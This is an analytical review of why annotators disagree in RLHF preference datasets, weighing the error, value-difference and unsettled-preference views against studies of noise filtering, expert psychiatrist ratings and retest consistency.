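Many datasets have only one label per item, so researchers can't compare annotators and instead look for labels that seem out of place. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, do this while training a reward model. Optimal transport matches two collections with the least total mismatch, and here it matches the recorded labels to the reward model's predictions. The mismatch is larger when the texts are less alike and when the label is further from the prediction. The matching leaves out a fixed share of the labels, so those that contradict the labels on similar texts tend to drop out of training.

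To decide how much to leave out, they estimate how many labels are wrong. They published these estimates for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Labelled by | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 data) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit comments) | People | 47.8% |

These figures come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a model's predictions, rather than from the optimal-transport method. They are the share of labels it flagged, and Pan and colleagues report no human check of those labels. The figures therefore measure how poorly a model can predict the labels, not how often annotators were wrong.

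The format of the data probably explains much of the range. The three datasets with low estimates have a separate rating for each response, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. Pan and colleagues' method scores responses one at a time, so a good response that lost to a better one can look mislabelled even though the annotator made no mistake. The low estimates also don't measure disagreement. If 3.6 percent of labels were independent errors, two annotators would disagree only about 7 percent of the time, far less often than people usually do when judging overall quality.

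Researchers usually test such filters by adding errors themselves. Pan and colleagues treated the three low-noise datasets as nearly clean and flipped 20 percent of the training labels. On HelpSteer, their method reduced the average squared prediction error from 0.083 to 0.063. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes tests with up to 30 percent of labels swapped at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also uses random swaps, to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". But a random swap is an error by construction, so a method that repairs such swaps may do nothing useful with labels from people who consistently want something else.

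Random errors also do limited damage to reward models. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced a quarter of a reward model's training labels with random ones. Its average accuracy fell from 84.3 to 80.4 percent on one benchmark and did not fall on another. With half the labels replaced, accuracy on the first benchmark was still 75.7 percent. If most disagreement were random error, reward models could learn the shared standard even when annotators disagreed often.

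Results on real labels fit the error view less neatly. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. Five techniques came in two versions, one that removed suspect labels and one that reversed them. Removal led to a higher-scoring language model in 16 of the 20 comparisons. If the suspect labels were simply mistakes, reversing them should have recovered the right answers and kept more data. The advantage of removal suggests that many were close calls or sound judgements. On HelpSteer2, eight of the 13 methods did worse than no cleaning.

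### Errors and minority preferences

A flagged label might be a mistake or a minority preference, and the labels alone cannot show which. Suppose 70 percent of labels call a response good. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a later paper from an overlapping team, use a standard equation to relate the observed share to the true one. If errors are equally likely in both directions, it becomes

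observed share = (1 − 2 × error rate) × true share + error rate.

A 70 percent preference for one response fits the data perfectly whether annotators made no errors and 30 percent really prefer the other response, or all of them share the same preference and 30 percent judged mistakenly.

*CleanRM* acknowledges that researchers generally can't work out error rates from noisy labels alone. It uses a small set of "clean" labels, which it suggests getting from experts or by asking several people. This lets researchers estimate the error rates, but it also makes those people's preferences the standard. In one of the paper's examples, one response gives practical help and the other offers empathy. The paper describes both as reasonable, yet it counts a preference for empathy as noise if the "true preference" is for practical help.

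The Dawid-Skene method has the same limitation. If seven annotators always prefer the more detailed response, three always prefer the shorter one, and every comparison sets detail against brevity, the method will estimate that the seven are always right and the three are always wrong. It will then treat a vote for the shorter response as evidence that the more detailed one is better. Swapping all the estimated true labels, along with the error rates, would fit the data equally well, and the method favours the majority only because its first guess came from a vote.

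Asking people to check labels helps, and in a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, peer checks raised agreement more than self-checks. Alpha rose to 0.69 when they kept only labels that most of an annotator's peers accepted, compared with 0.50 after self-checks. Some of that gain may have come from removing slips that annotators had missed in their own labels, but peer review can also remove a legitimate minority reading. The automatic error detectors in the study were much worse than people at finding the labels that annotators had themselves withdrawn.

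### Systematic errors

The main objection to the error view is that errors caused by tiredness or close calls should be random. An annotator's departures from the majority on one set of comparisons should therefore not predict their departures on the next. If the same people keep choosing the shorter response, they probably prefer short responses.

Defenders of the error view can reply that people also make systematic errors. Many annotators may mistake length for thoroughness or confidence for accuracy. Suppose the shorter of two responses is better by 1 point, but some annotators overrate the longer one by 2 points because of its length. A biased annotator will choose the longer response 73 percent of the time. If everyone has the bias, two annotators disagree 39 percent of the time, the same as without it, but the majority is now wrong. If only half have it, disagreement rises to 50 percent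 and follows a stable pattern, even though everyone would agree if they judged the responses correctly.

Shared biases also undermine the methods for finding errors. The Dawid-Skene method assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how such methods perform when observers' mistakes are related. If most annotators are swayed by length, their agreement will make them look reliable, and the few who read more carefully will look error-prone.

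The reply works only if we can recognise a bias as an error without counting votes. This is easier with a bias towards confident responses, because a fact-check can show that a confident response is wrong, and most annotators would then want to change their label. It is harder with a bias towards long responses. An annotator who chooses a long response because it looks thorough, and later notices that it is mostly padding, has made a mistake by their own standard. But another annotator may read both responses closely and still want the extra detail, in which case they have made no error.

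## The view that disagreement reflects real differences in values and taste

Some researchers think that annotators often disagree because their values and tastes differ, not because anyone made a mistake. On this view, each label accurately records what the annotator considers better.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Disagreement follows patterns.
2. The patterns come from standards that people hold stably and could defend.
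3. No further fact would show that one side is wrong.
4. Therefore, anyone who treats the dissenting labels as errors misdescribes them.

Together, the premises rule out random slips, biases people would disown if they noticed them, and disagreements in which one side is misinformed. The conclusion is only about what the labels mean, so a developer could accept it and still average the labels for lack of a better way to train a single model.

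### Human label variation

The argument predates RLHF and grew out of research in which people labelled the meaning of sentences, a task that seemed to have right answers. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked crowdworkers and medical experts which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents to a disease in patients with kidney failure. Some annotators said the agents caused the disease, and others said the disease was a side effect. Aroyo and Welty argue that both readings are reasonable.

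They also found that disagreement carried information about the sentence. Annotators all agreed that antibiotics treat typhus when they read that antibiotics were the first-line treatment. Annotators split when they read only that antibiotics were in short supply, so people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus.

The medical experts agreed on just 30 percent of sentences. They often marked a relation because they knew it to be true, even if the sentence didn't express it, while the crowdworkers read more literally. This example fits the argument poorly, because if the question had clearly asked whether the sentence itself states the relation, the experts' answers would have been wrong. Aroyo and Welty hold that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", yet they report accuracy scores of 0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts. The case for value differences needs only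 the weaker claim that some questions lack a single right answer.

Aroyo and Welty also do not treat all disagreement as meaningful. They count a worker's labels as low quality if the worker regularly departs from the crowd and rarely agrees with any other worker. This is a workable test of whether disagreement follows a pattern, although someone with a rare but sincere taste would fail it.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 online workers, who moved a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. If disagreement is noise around one true answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve, wider for harder pairs. If people fall into camps, two curves should fit better. Extra curves always fit existing data more closely, so the researchers held back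 ten ratings for each pair and checked how well the curves predicted them.

On 20 percent of the 496 pairs that remained after quality checks, the second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Adding curves often improved the predictions and rarely made them worse. On one pair, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something is always forceful. The researchers had rescaled each worker's ratings, so these splits cannot be explained by some workers habitually pushing the slider further than others. Most pairs, however, showed a single cluster of ratings, as the error view predicts.

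The analysis examined each sentence pair separately, so it can't show whether the same workers agreed with each other across pairs. A split into two groups on one pair is therefore not evidence that there are two kinds of people. People who disagree about the word "swat" probably don't differ in their values.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for this kind of disagreement. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold, and reserves "error" for things like lapses of attention. People nearly always agree on whether a picture contains a bird, but they often disagree on whether a comment is toxic. Plank suggests that the item may be ambiguous, the annotator may be unsure, people may hold different opinions, or more than one answer may be correct. Of these, only differences of opinion are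 plausibly differences in values, so showing that labels vary for reasons other than error does not show that values differ.

The idea now has many supporters. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from seven leading venues between 2020 and 2025 and criticised the field for treating disagreement as technical noise, which they call the "consensus trap". *Hidden Consensus* (2026) applies the point to RLHF. When a request has several valid interpretations, how developers combine the labels determines which interpretations the model can learn from.

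Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that developers should now preserve variation in annotators' judgements as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it embodies the plurality of human values. By their account, researchers first discarded this variation as noise and later used it as a signal to improve their models. Where a system has to give one answer, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a single binding ruling but also record the dissenting opinions.

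That is a separate moral claim and doesn't follow from the three premises. Someone can accept that liking bullet points isn't a mistake and still think the preference isn't worth preserving. Xu and colleagues also concede that telling variation from error is hard in practice. They rely on Zhang and colleagues' *Diverging Preferences* for evidence that preference data contain far more variation than error.

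### What people disagree about in preference data

Zhang and colleagues found that preferences diverged in 39 percent of MultiPref's comparisons and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. MultiPref's annotators compared the responses directly, while HelpSteer2's scored each response from 1 to 5. For HelpSteer2, the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

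Annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses in 11 percent of all MultiPref comparisons and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 comparisons. These cases are the hardest to dismiss as near-ties, and they make up only slightly more than a quarter of the diverging comparisons in MultiPref.

To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 more comparisons from each dataset. The table gives the share of diverging comparisons to which each cause applied.

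| Cause | Example of the choice | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, the model introduces itself or shows a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
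| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, pitched at different readers | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | A mathematical answer that offers an algorithm for a different problem | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | Rejecting or answering a question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Helping or not with a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
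| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |

Each column adds up to about 160 percent because a comparison could have several causes. With samples this small, the larger percentages could easily be off by ten points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotator errors. The errors row supports this conclusion, since even in HelpSteer2 errors played a part in only about a quarter of the diverging comparisons. But the predilections are mostly for length, layout and style. Safety was a cause in 16 percent of MultiPref's diverging comparisons, or roughly 6 percent of all its comparisons, and in none of the HelpSteer2 sample. The difference is probably due to the prompts, because MultiPref took some of them from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests. How often annotators'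 moral values clash in a dataset therefore depends partly on how often its prompts raise a moral question.

Other disagreements in the table seem to come more from missing information than from differences in taste. A physics student and a curious child need different accounts of Schrödinger's cat. Annotators can't tell from the prompt which of them is asking, so each annotator has to imagine a reader. Two annotators with the same taste could choose differently because they imagined different readers.

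The classification is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts and the labels, without asking the annotators why they chose as they did. Even among themselves, the researchers agreed on the exact set of causes with a kappa of just under 0.6. If one response is nearly seven times as long as the other and the annotators split, length is a reasonable explanation, but they could also have split because they liked both responses and wavered between them.

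### The psychiatrists' study

The most detailed evidence for stable, defensible standards comes from Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages from people with mental health problems, without knowing which model had written each response. They rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a rubric that described every level. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and discussing practice ratings.

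Agreement was still poor. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, so differences between the responses accounted for less than a third of the variation in ratings on every factor.

| Factor | ICC | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
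| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide, self-harm and psychosis. Ratings typically differed from the three psychiatrists' average by 0.60 points for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. That gap is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. The pattern was stronger among the ten most disputed responses, seven of which were about suicide or self-harm.

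Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three clinical outlooks. Rater A put safety first, looking mainly at whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could drive them away. Rater C stressed culture and social context, because advice that suits one community may be wrong for another. According to Jafari and colleagues, all three outlooks are legitimate in psychiatry, and averaging the ratings reflects none of them.

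The disagreement followed a pattern. Rater A gave a higher score than Rater C in 52 percent of cases and a lower one in 15 percent. If the two had differed only through random errors, these shares would have been about equal.

It is less clear that the pattern came from the three outlooks. The widest gap was on boundaries, which measures how clearly a response conveys an AI's limits and recommends professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In the interview, Rater C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the adviser was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

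Jafari and colleagues call this a genuine disagreement about the proper role of AI, but the rubric's wording could have produced the same scores. The rubric describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted." Many responses apparently recommended professional care, did not overstep and contained no disclaimer. Such a response matches half of each description, so raters will give it a 2 if they look for the disclaimer and a 4 if they look for the recommendation.

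The researchers could separate these explanations by splitting the factor in two: whether a response mentioned that it came from an AI, and whether it recommended professional help. All three psychiatrists would presumably agree on both, and could then say how much each should count. If Rater C still insisted on the reminder and Rater A still thought it unnecessary, they would have a real difference in standards on that point. Both explanations may be partly right, since people often interpret an unclear instruction in favour of what they care about.

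The harm scores raise another doubt. In the published rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C, who gave higher scores, saw less danger in the responses than either colleague. Jafari and colleagues take the scores to mean that Rater C found the responses unusually harmful, and cite this as evidence of a coherent outlook. That would mean Rater C expected death or irreversible harm from almost every response, which is hard to believe. Rater C more likely thought the responses were safe but inadequate, which could also be a coherent outlook, but not the one Jafari and colleagues describe.

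Some of the measured disagreement would also have little effect on preference labels. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that some raters scored low when another scored high. A constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, because the raters would differ on every item, while two scores drawn at random from the pool would differ only half the time. But neither rater would have preferred any response to any other. Rater C's boundary scores are nearly constant, so when comparing two responses on boundaries, Rater C would usually have called a tie and seldom have contradicted Rater A.

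The study has only three raters, each with a different outlook, so it can't separate the effect of an outlook from the rater's personal habits. The interviews also took place after the ratings, and people are good at finding principles to explain choices they have already made. Jafari and colleagues present their results as proof that such disagreement can exist, and acknowledge that the results would have to be replicated with other panels before anyone generalises from them.

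### Whether more facts would settle the dispute

Even a stable and thoughtful standard may rest on a factual belief. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly and worse if it doesn't, so an annotator's choice depends on how well they think the car can drive.

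Suppose two annotators both value a quick arrival at 10, a slow arrival at 5 and a fall from the cliff at −100. If the chance of a fall is q, the cliff road is worth

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q,

which is more than 5 only when q is below about 4.5 percent. An annotator who puts the risk at 1 percent will choose the cliff road, and one who puts it at 10 percent will choose the long way round. They disagree completely about the label although their values are identical. Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment with people, in which they changed participants' preferences by first influencing their beliefs about what the AI could do.

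Rater B holds a belief of this kind. Whether people in distress abandon a chat after a cold reply is a question about behaviour, and researchers could study it by tracking what users do next. They could study in the same way whether reminding people that the adviser is an AI makes them less dependent on it. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." That fairly describes what psychiatrists can check today, but the lack of a test doesn't mean there is nothing to find out.

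Better evidence would probably reduce the disagreement but not end it. If a large trial found that the reminder made some users less dependent on the AI but caused others to leave before they got help, raters A and C could accept all the results and still weigh the harm of dependence against the harm of leaving early differently. That would be a difference in values, and nobody knows how much of the present disagreement would remain once the evidence was settled.

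The distinction matters to a developer who has to combine the labels. If two psychiatrists differ about how likely a reply is to drive someone away, the average of their estimates is a sensible guess at the true likelihood. If they agree on the likelihood but differ about how much driving the person away matters, an average is a compromise that neither may accept. Jafari and colleagues' objection to averaging is therefore strongest where the disagreement is about values, but their study doesn't show how much of the disagreement was about values.

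Whether disagreement reflects taste depends a lot on what annotators are asked to judge. People who report which of two responses they prefer can hardly be wrong about their own tastes, such as whether they like headings. But if they are asked which response is better for the person who wrote the prompt, they are predicting someone else's reaction, and that person could correct them. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 judged replies to their own messages, so they knew what they had wanted. An annotator who reads a stranger's question about Schrödinger's cat has to guess what the stranger wanted, and one more fact about the stranger might settle which response is better.

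More context doesn't always reduce disagreement, though. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran a second experiment in which workers made the same judgement after seeing only two words, two sentences or a paragraph. They expected the extra text to reduce disagreement, but the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. In one case, most people agreed that boating may or may not involve a picnic, but they split into two groups after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal.

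Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain the higher variance but not the separate groups. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people fall back on the same conventional meaning when they have little context, and that a surrounding paragraph gives them more to interpret differently. Their result is a reason not to assume that any added information will reduce disagreement, but they did not test whether knowing what the user wants would.

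### Whether people keep to the same standard

No one judged the same item twice in any of these studies, so the studies can't show directly that anyone's standard is stable. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists rated each response once. Zhang and colleagues classified the causes of disagreement one comparison at a time, but MultiPref's 189 annotators labelled an average of about 225 comparisons each, which should be enough to check whether the people who chose the shorter response on some prompts also chose it on others.

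Some indirect evidence supports this view. Rater C could hardly have given 332 responses the same score by accident, and a rule described in the interview explains the scores. Jafari and colleagues also cite earlier research on conversational AI in which annotators' demographic characteristics predicted how they disagreed about safety. Random mistakes would not correlate with age or background. But differences in experience or knowledge might, so demographic patterns are better evidence that disagreement is systematic than that it comes from values.

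Both the error view and the value view usually assume that the annotator had a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that researchers who defend value diversity have mainly disputed that combining the labels recovers a true signal. They have given less attention to two earlier assumptions, that each annotator holds a preference about the responses and that the task captures it. Both assumptions probably hold for someone who has long disliked padding, but they may not hold for someone who has never thought about whether a comparison of hot pots needs headings and has to choose within a minute.

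## The view that many answers are not settled preferences

An annotator who has to choose between two responses will choose one, whether or not they prefer it. For this reason, Ghafouri and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether annotators' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. If many annotators had no preference, their disagreements may be neither mistakes about a shared standard nor clashes of values. They expect annotators to lack a preference mainly on vague, unfamiliar or value-laden questions, such as whether a response is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

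### Why people answer without a settled preference

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after comparing people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues, the correlation between their answers was so low that many people seemed to be answering at random. People answer anyway because they want to cooperate or don't want to look ignorant, and the results change a lot when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option. An annotator who has to score a chatbot's reply to "Hello" may also have no view.

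A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made ranking of the options and build one from whatever seems relevant at the time. In earlier experiments, people chose one gamble over another but then put a higher value on the one they had turned down. An annotator might likewise reward a summary on Monday for being short and mark it down on Thursday for missing details. Unlike a non-attitude, such an answer carries some information, because the annotator cares about both brevity and detail.

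Annotators may also read the question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third offering advice they can act on. Each may have a stable preference, so asking them again would not reveal the different interpretations. This may partly explain why the psychiatrists gave the same disclaimers such different scores.

### The PRISM and PluriHarms tests

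Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two public datasets, both with scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses in their own conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36 percent) in PluriHarms. For the median annotator, the share of inconsistent pairs was 56 percent in PRISM and 37 percent in PluriHarms.

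The PRISM figures probably overstate the problem. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the person was scoring different text, so a different score may have been correct. The median of 56 percent seems to come from a pool of about 44,000 pairs, of which 55 percent were inconsistent. That rate stayed between 54 and 55 percent whether the researchers required identical prompts or only loosely similar ones. If the rate measured unstable judgements of the same content, it should have fallen as the content became more alike.

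For a stricter test, the researchers narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. They then sorted these pairs by the likely cause of the difference.

| Category | Pairs | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
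| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting are hard to reconcile with any single view about greetings. But the 44 pairs can't be used to estimate how common such answers are, because the researchers selected only repeats with inconsistent scores. The greeting alone may account for three of the pairs, since its three scores can be paired in three ways.

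The rate also depends on the researchers' choice of a 15-point threshold, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's paired scores. When they raised the threshold to two standard deviations, calculated separately for each person, the rate in a wider PRISM pool fell from 54 to 21 percent. And a person can move a score by 15 points without changing their mind about which of two responses is better.

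The researchers sorted the cases by their own judgement, generally calling a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible reason to have a preference about the content. It is unsurprising, then, that all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that category. But PRISM's scores come from live conversations, and "You're welcome" may deserve a better score after good advice than after bad. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and that having no view and having a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

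PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers examined seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged that in four pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. The 36 percent figure therefore includes some differences that annotators were right to make. They judged that the other three pairs made the same request in different words. On those, 29 percent of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30.

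One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Few people would defend that gap. Another of the three pairs is less convincing as evidence of inconsistency. One prompt is about how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other is a request for detailed steps, so someone could consistently consider the second more harmful. Almost everyone rated the last pair, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, as harmless.

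Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6 percent of prompts, removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. For this result they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings.

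This ratio can be high because an annotator is unstable or because they are discerning. Someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a 95 gets a low ratio, but someone who gives the mild ones 20 and the dangerous ones 90 gets a high ratio, even if they would give exactly the same scores next week.

By this measure, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be more permissive. But people who rate nearly everything in a theme close to 100 have little room to vary, so their high ratings may make them look consistent.

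The researchers simulated panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. A small panel's verdict therefore depends on who is on it, but this doesn't show that the excluded people had no preferences.

### Asking the same people again

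Exact repeats are a more direct test if researchers report all of them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study of chatbots that remember their users. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair was written with access to personal memories and the other without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

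They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent (34 of 46) when they had first called one response "much better" and 59 percent (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction. The researchers then tested their reward model only on "much better" choices, which left out the subtle comparisons.

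These participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. The researchers had also picked pairs with substantial differences. Even so, the participants failed to repeat almost a third of their choices. Some of those choices may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other response, so complete reversals were probably rarer.

A retest rate of 68 percent is what one would see if everyone had a fairly strong but imperfect leaning on every pair. If there are no ties, someone who chooses the same response 80 percent of the time will give two different answers 32 percent of the time, just as two random people will disagree 32 percent of the time when 80 percent of a population prefers one response. The 32 percent of answers that changed were therefore not necessarily random.

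In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on a moral question. Over three to five sessions, they asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They showed six of the choices twice in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of the details.

Participants departed from their own usual choice between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient and less consistent when the details were more mixed. At a departure rate of 20 percent, two answers from the same person would match about 68 percent of the time, the same as in the memory study. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would depart from their more frequent answer about 34 percent of the time on average, so even the hardest cases did not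 produce purely random answers.

Keswani and colleagues allow that some changes in participants' choices may not be noise. Some participants relied on fewer details in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Their early choices are the better guide to their values if they were tired, but the later ones are better if they had learned what mattered. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

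People can also be very consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate from 1 to 5 how similar two chatbot responses were, first overall and then separately in meaning and form. Each person saw three pairs again with the responses in reverse order, which gave 24 repeats for each type of rating. They gave the same score in 16 of the 24 repeats for overall similarity, 19 for meaning and 18 for form, and no score changed by more than one point.

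Yet the same people often disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 for overall similarity, 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. People agreed least about meaning, even though their own ratings of it were the most stable. This suggests that they had different standards rather than no standards.

Memory may partly explain the high stability. Annotators saw repeats at least 12 items after the original, or roughly nine minutes later at the average pace, while the gap was days in the kidney and chatbot-memory studies. Rating similarity is also a narrower task than saying which response is better, and Qiu and colleagues gave their annotators worked examples.

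*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports much less consistent scoring. Two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time, and their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42). The 250 texts included some on which the first scores had differed by more than 50 points. At least one of the first scores for each of those texts was probably unusual, so scores on a typical set of texts would probably be more stable.

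### Defending a choice one did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators recognise their own choices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explained half of their choices. For four of each worker's explanations, the page secretly presented the rejected response as the worker's choice. Workers did not point out the swap in 91 percent of the 200 cases. One worker had chosen a response that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page instead showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

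Wu interprets this as evidence that annotators construct their preferences. But nobody had to choose again, so the experiment can't show that the original choices were unstable. A worker may have chosen for good reasons, forgotten the exact text and trusted the page to show the right response. Some explanations also referred to the response the worker had originally chosen, and 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

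The experiment is stronger evidence that people's explanations are unreliable than that their choices are. If people can fluently justify a response they rejected, the reasons they write down after a real choice may have had little to do with that choice. This concern applies to the written justifications annotators give for datasets such as HelpSteer3, and to interviews like those with the three psychiatrists.

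### Changing the format

If people construct preferences while answering, changing the question's format should change some of their answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students and 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data. Each item was a conversation with two possible responses, and two students judged each item in two formats at different times. In one, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose A, B or neither, and said how much better their choice was.

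Two students made the same choice on 59 percent of items when they compared the responses directly, and on 54 percent when the researchers worked out their choices from the separate ratings. A student's own choices matched across the two formats only 60 percent of the time, about as often as two students' choices matched within the same format. In most mismatches, the student had a preference in one format and none in the other. Students chose opposite responses in only 12 percent of cases.

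The disputed items also changed with the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item disputed when the two students' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the disputed items in the two formats was 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no shared items) to 1 (identical sets). The correlation between the sizes of the disagreements in the two formats was only 0.2. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item, and that very few items are ambiguous in both formats.

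This is evidence against the idea that some items are inherently contested. If the disagreement came from the items and the students' lasting values, the same students should have disagreed about the same items both times. A developer who filters out disputed items, or studies them to learn what people disagree about, may get a quite different set after changing the format.

Some items may still be inherently contested. About 10 percent of the ratings and 13 percent of the comparisons were in dispute, and two unrelated sets of that size would have an overlap of only about 0.11. A dispute also means something different in each format. If one student gives both responses a 5 and another gives both a 2, their ratings are three points apart, but in a comparison both students might say that neither response is better.

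The study also had no control group that repeated the same format, so researchers cannot tell how much of the change in the list of disputed items was due to the format. Some of it could have come from ordinary variation in people's answers from one occasion to the next.

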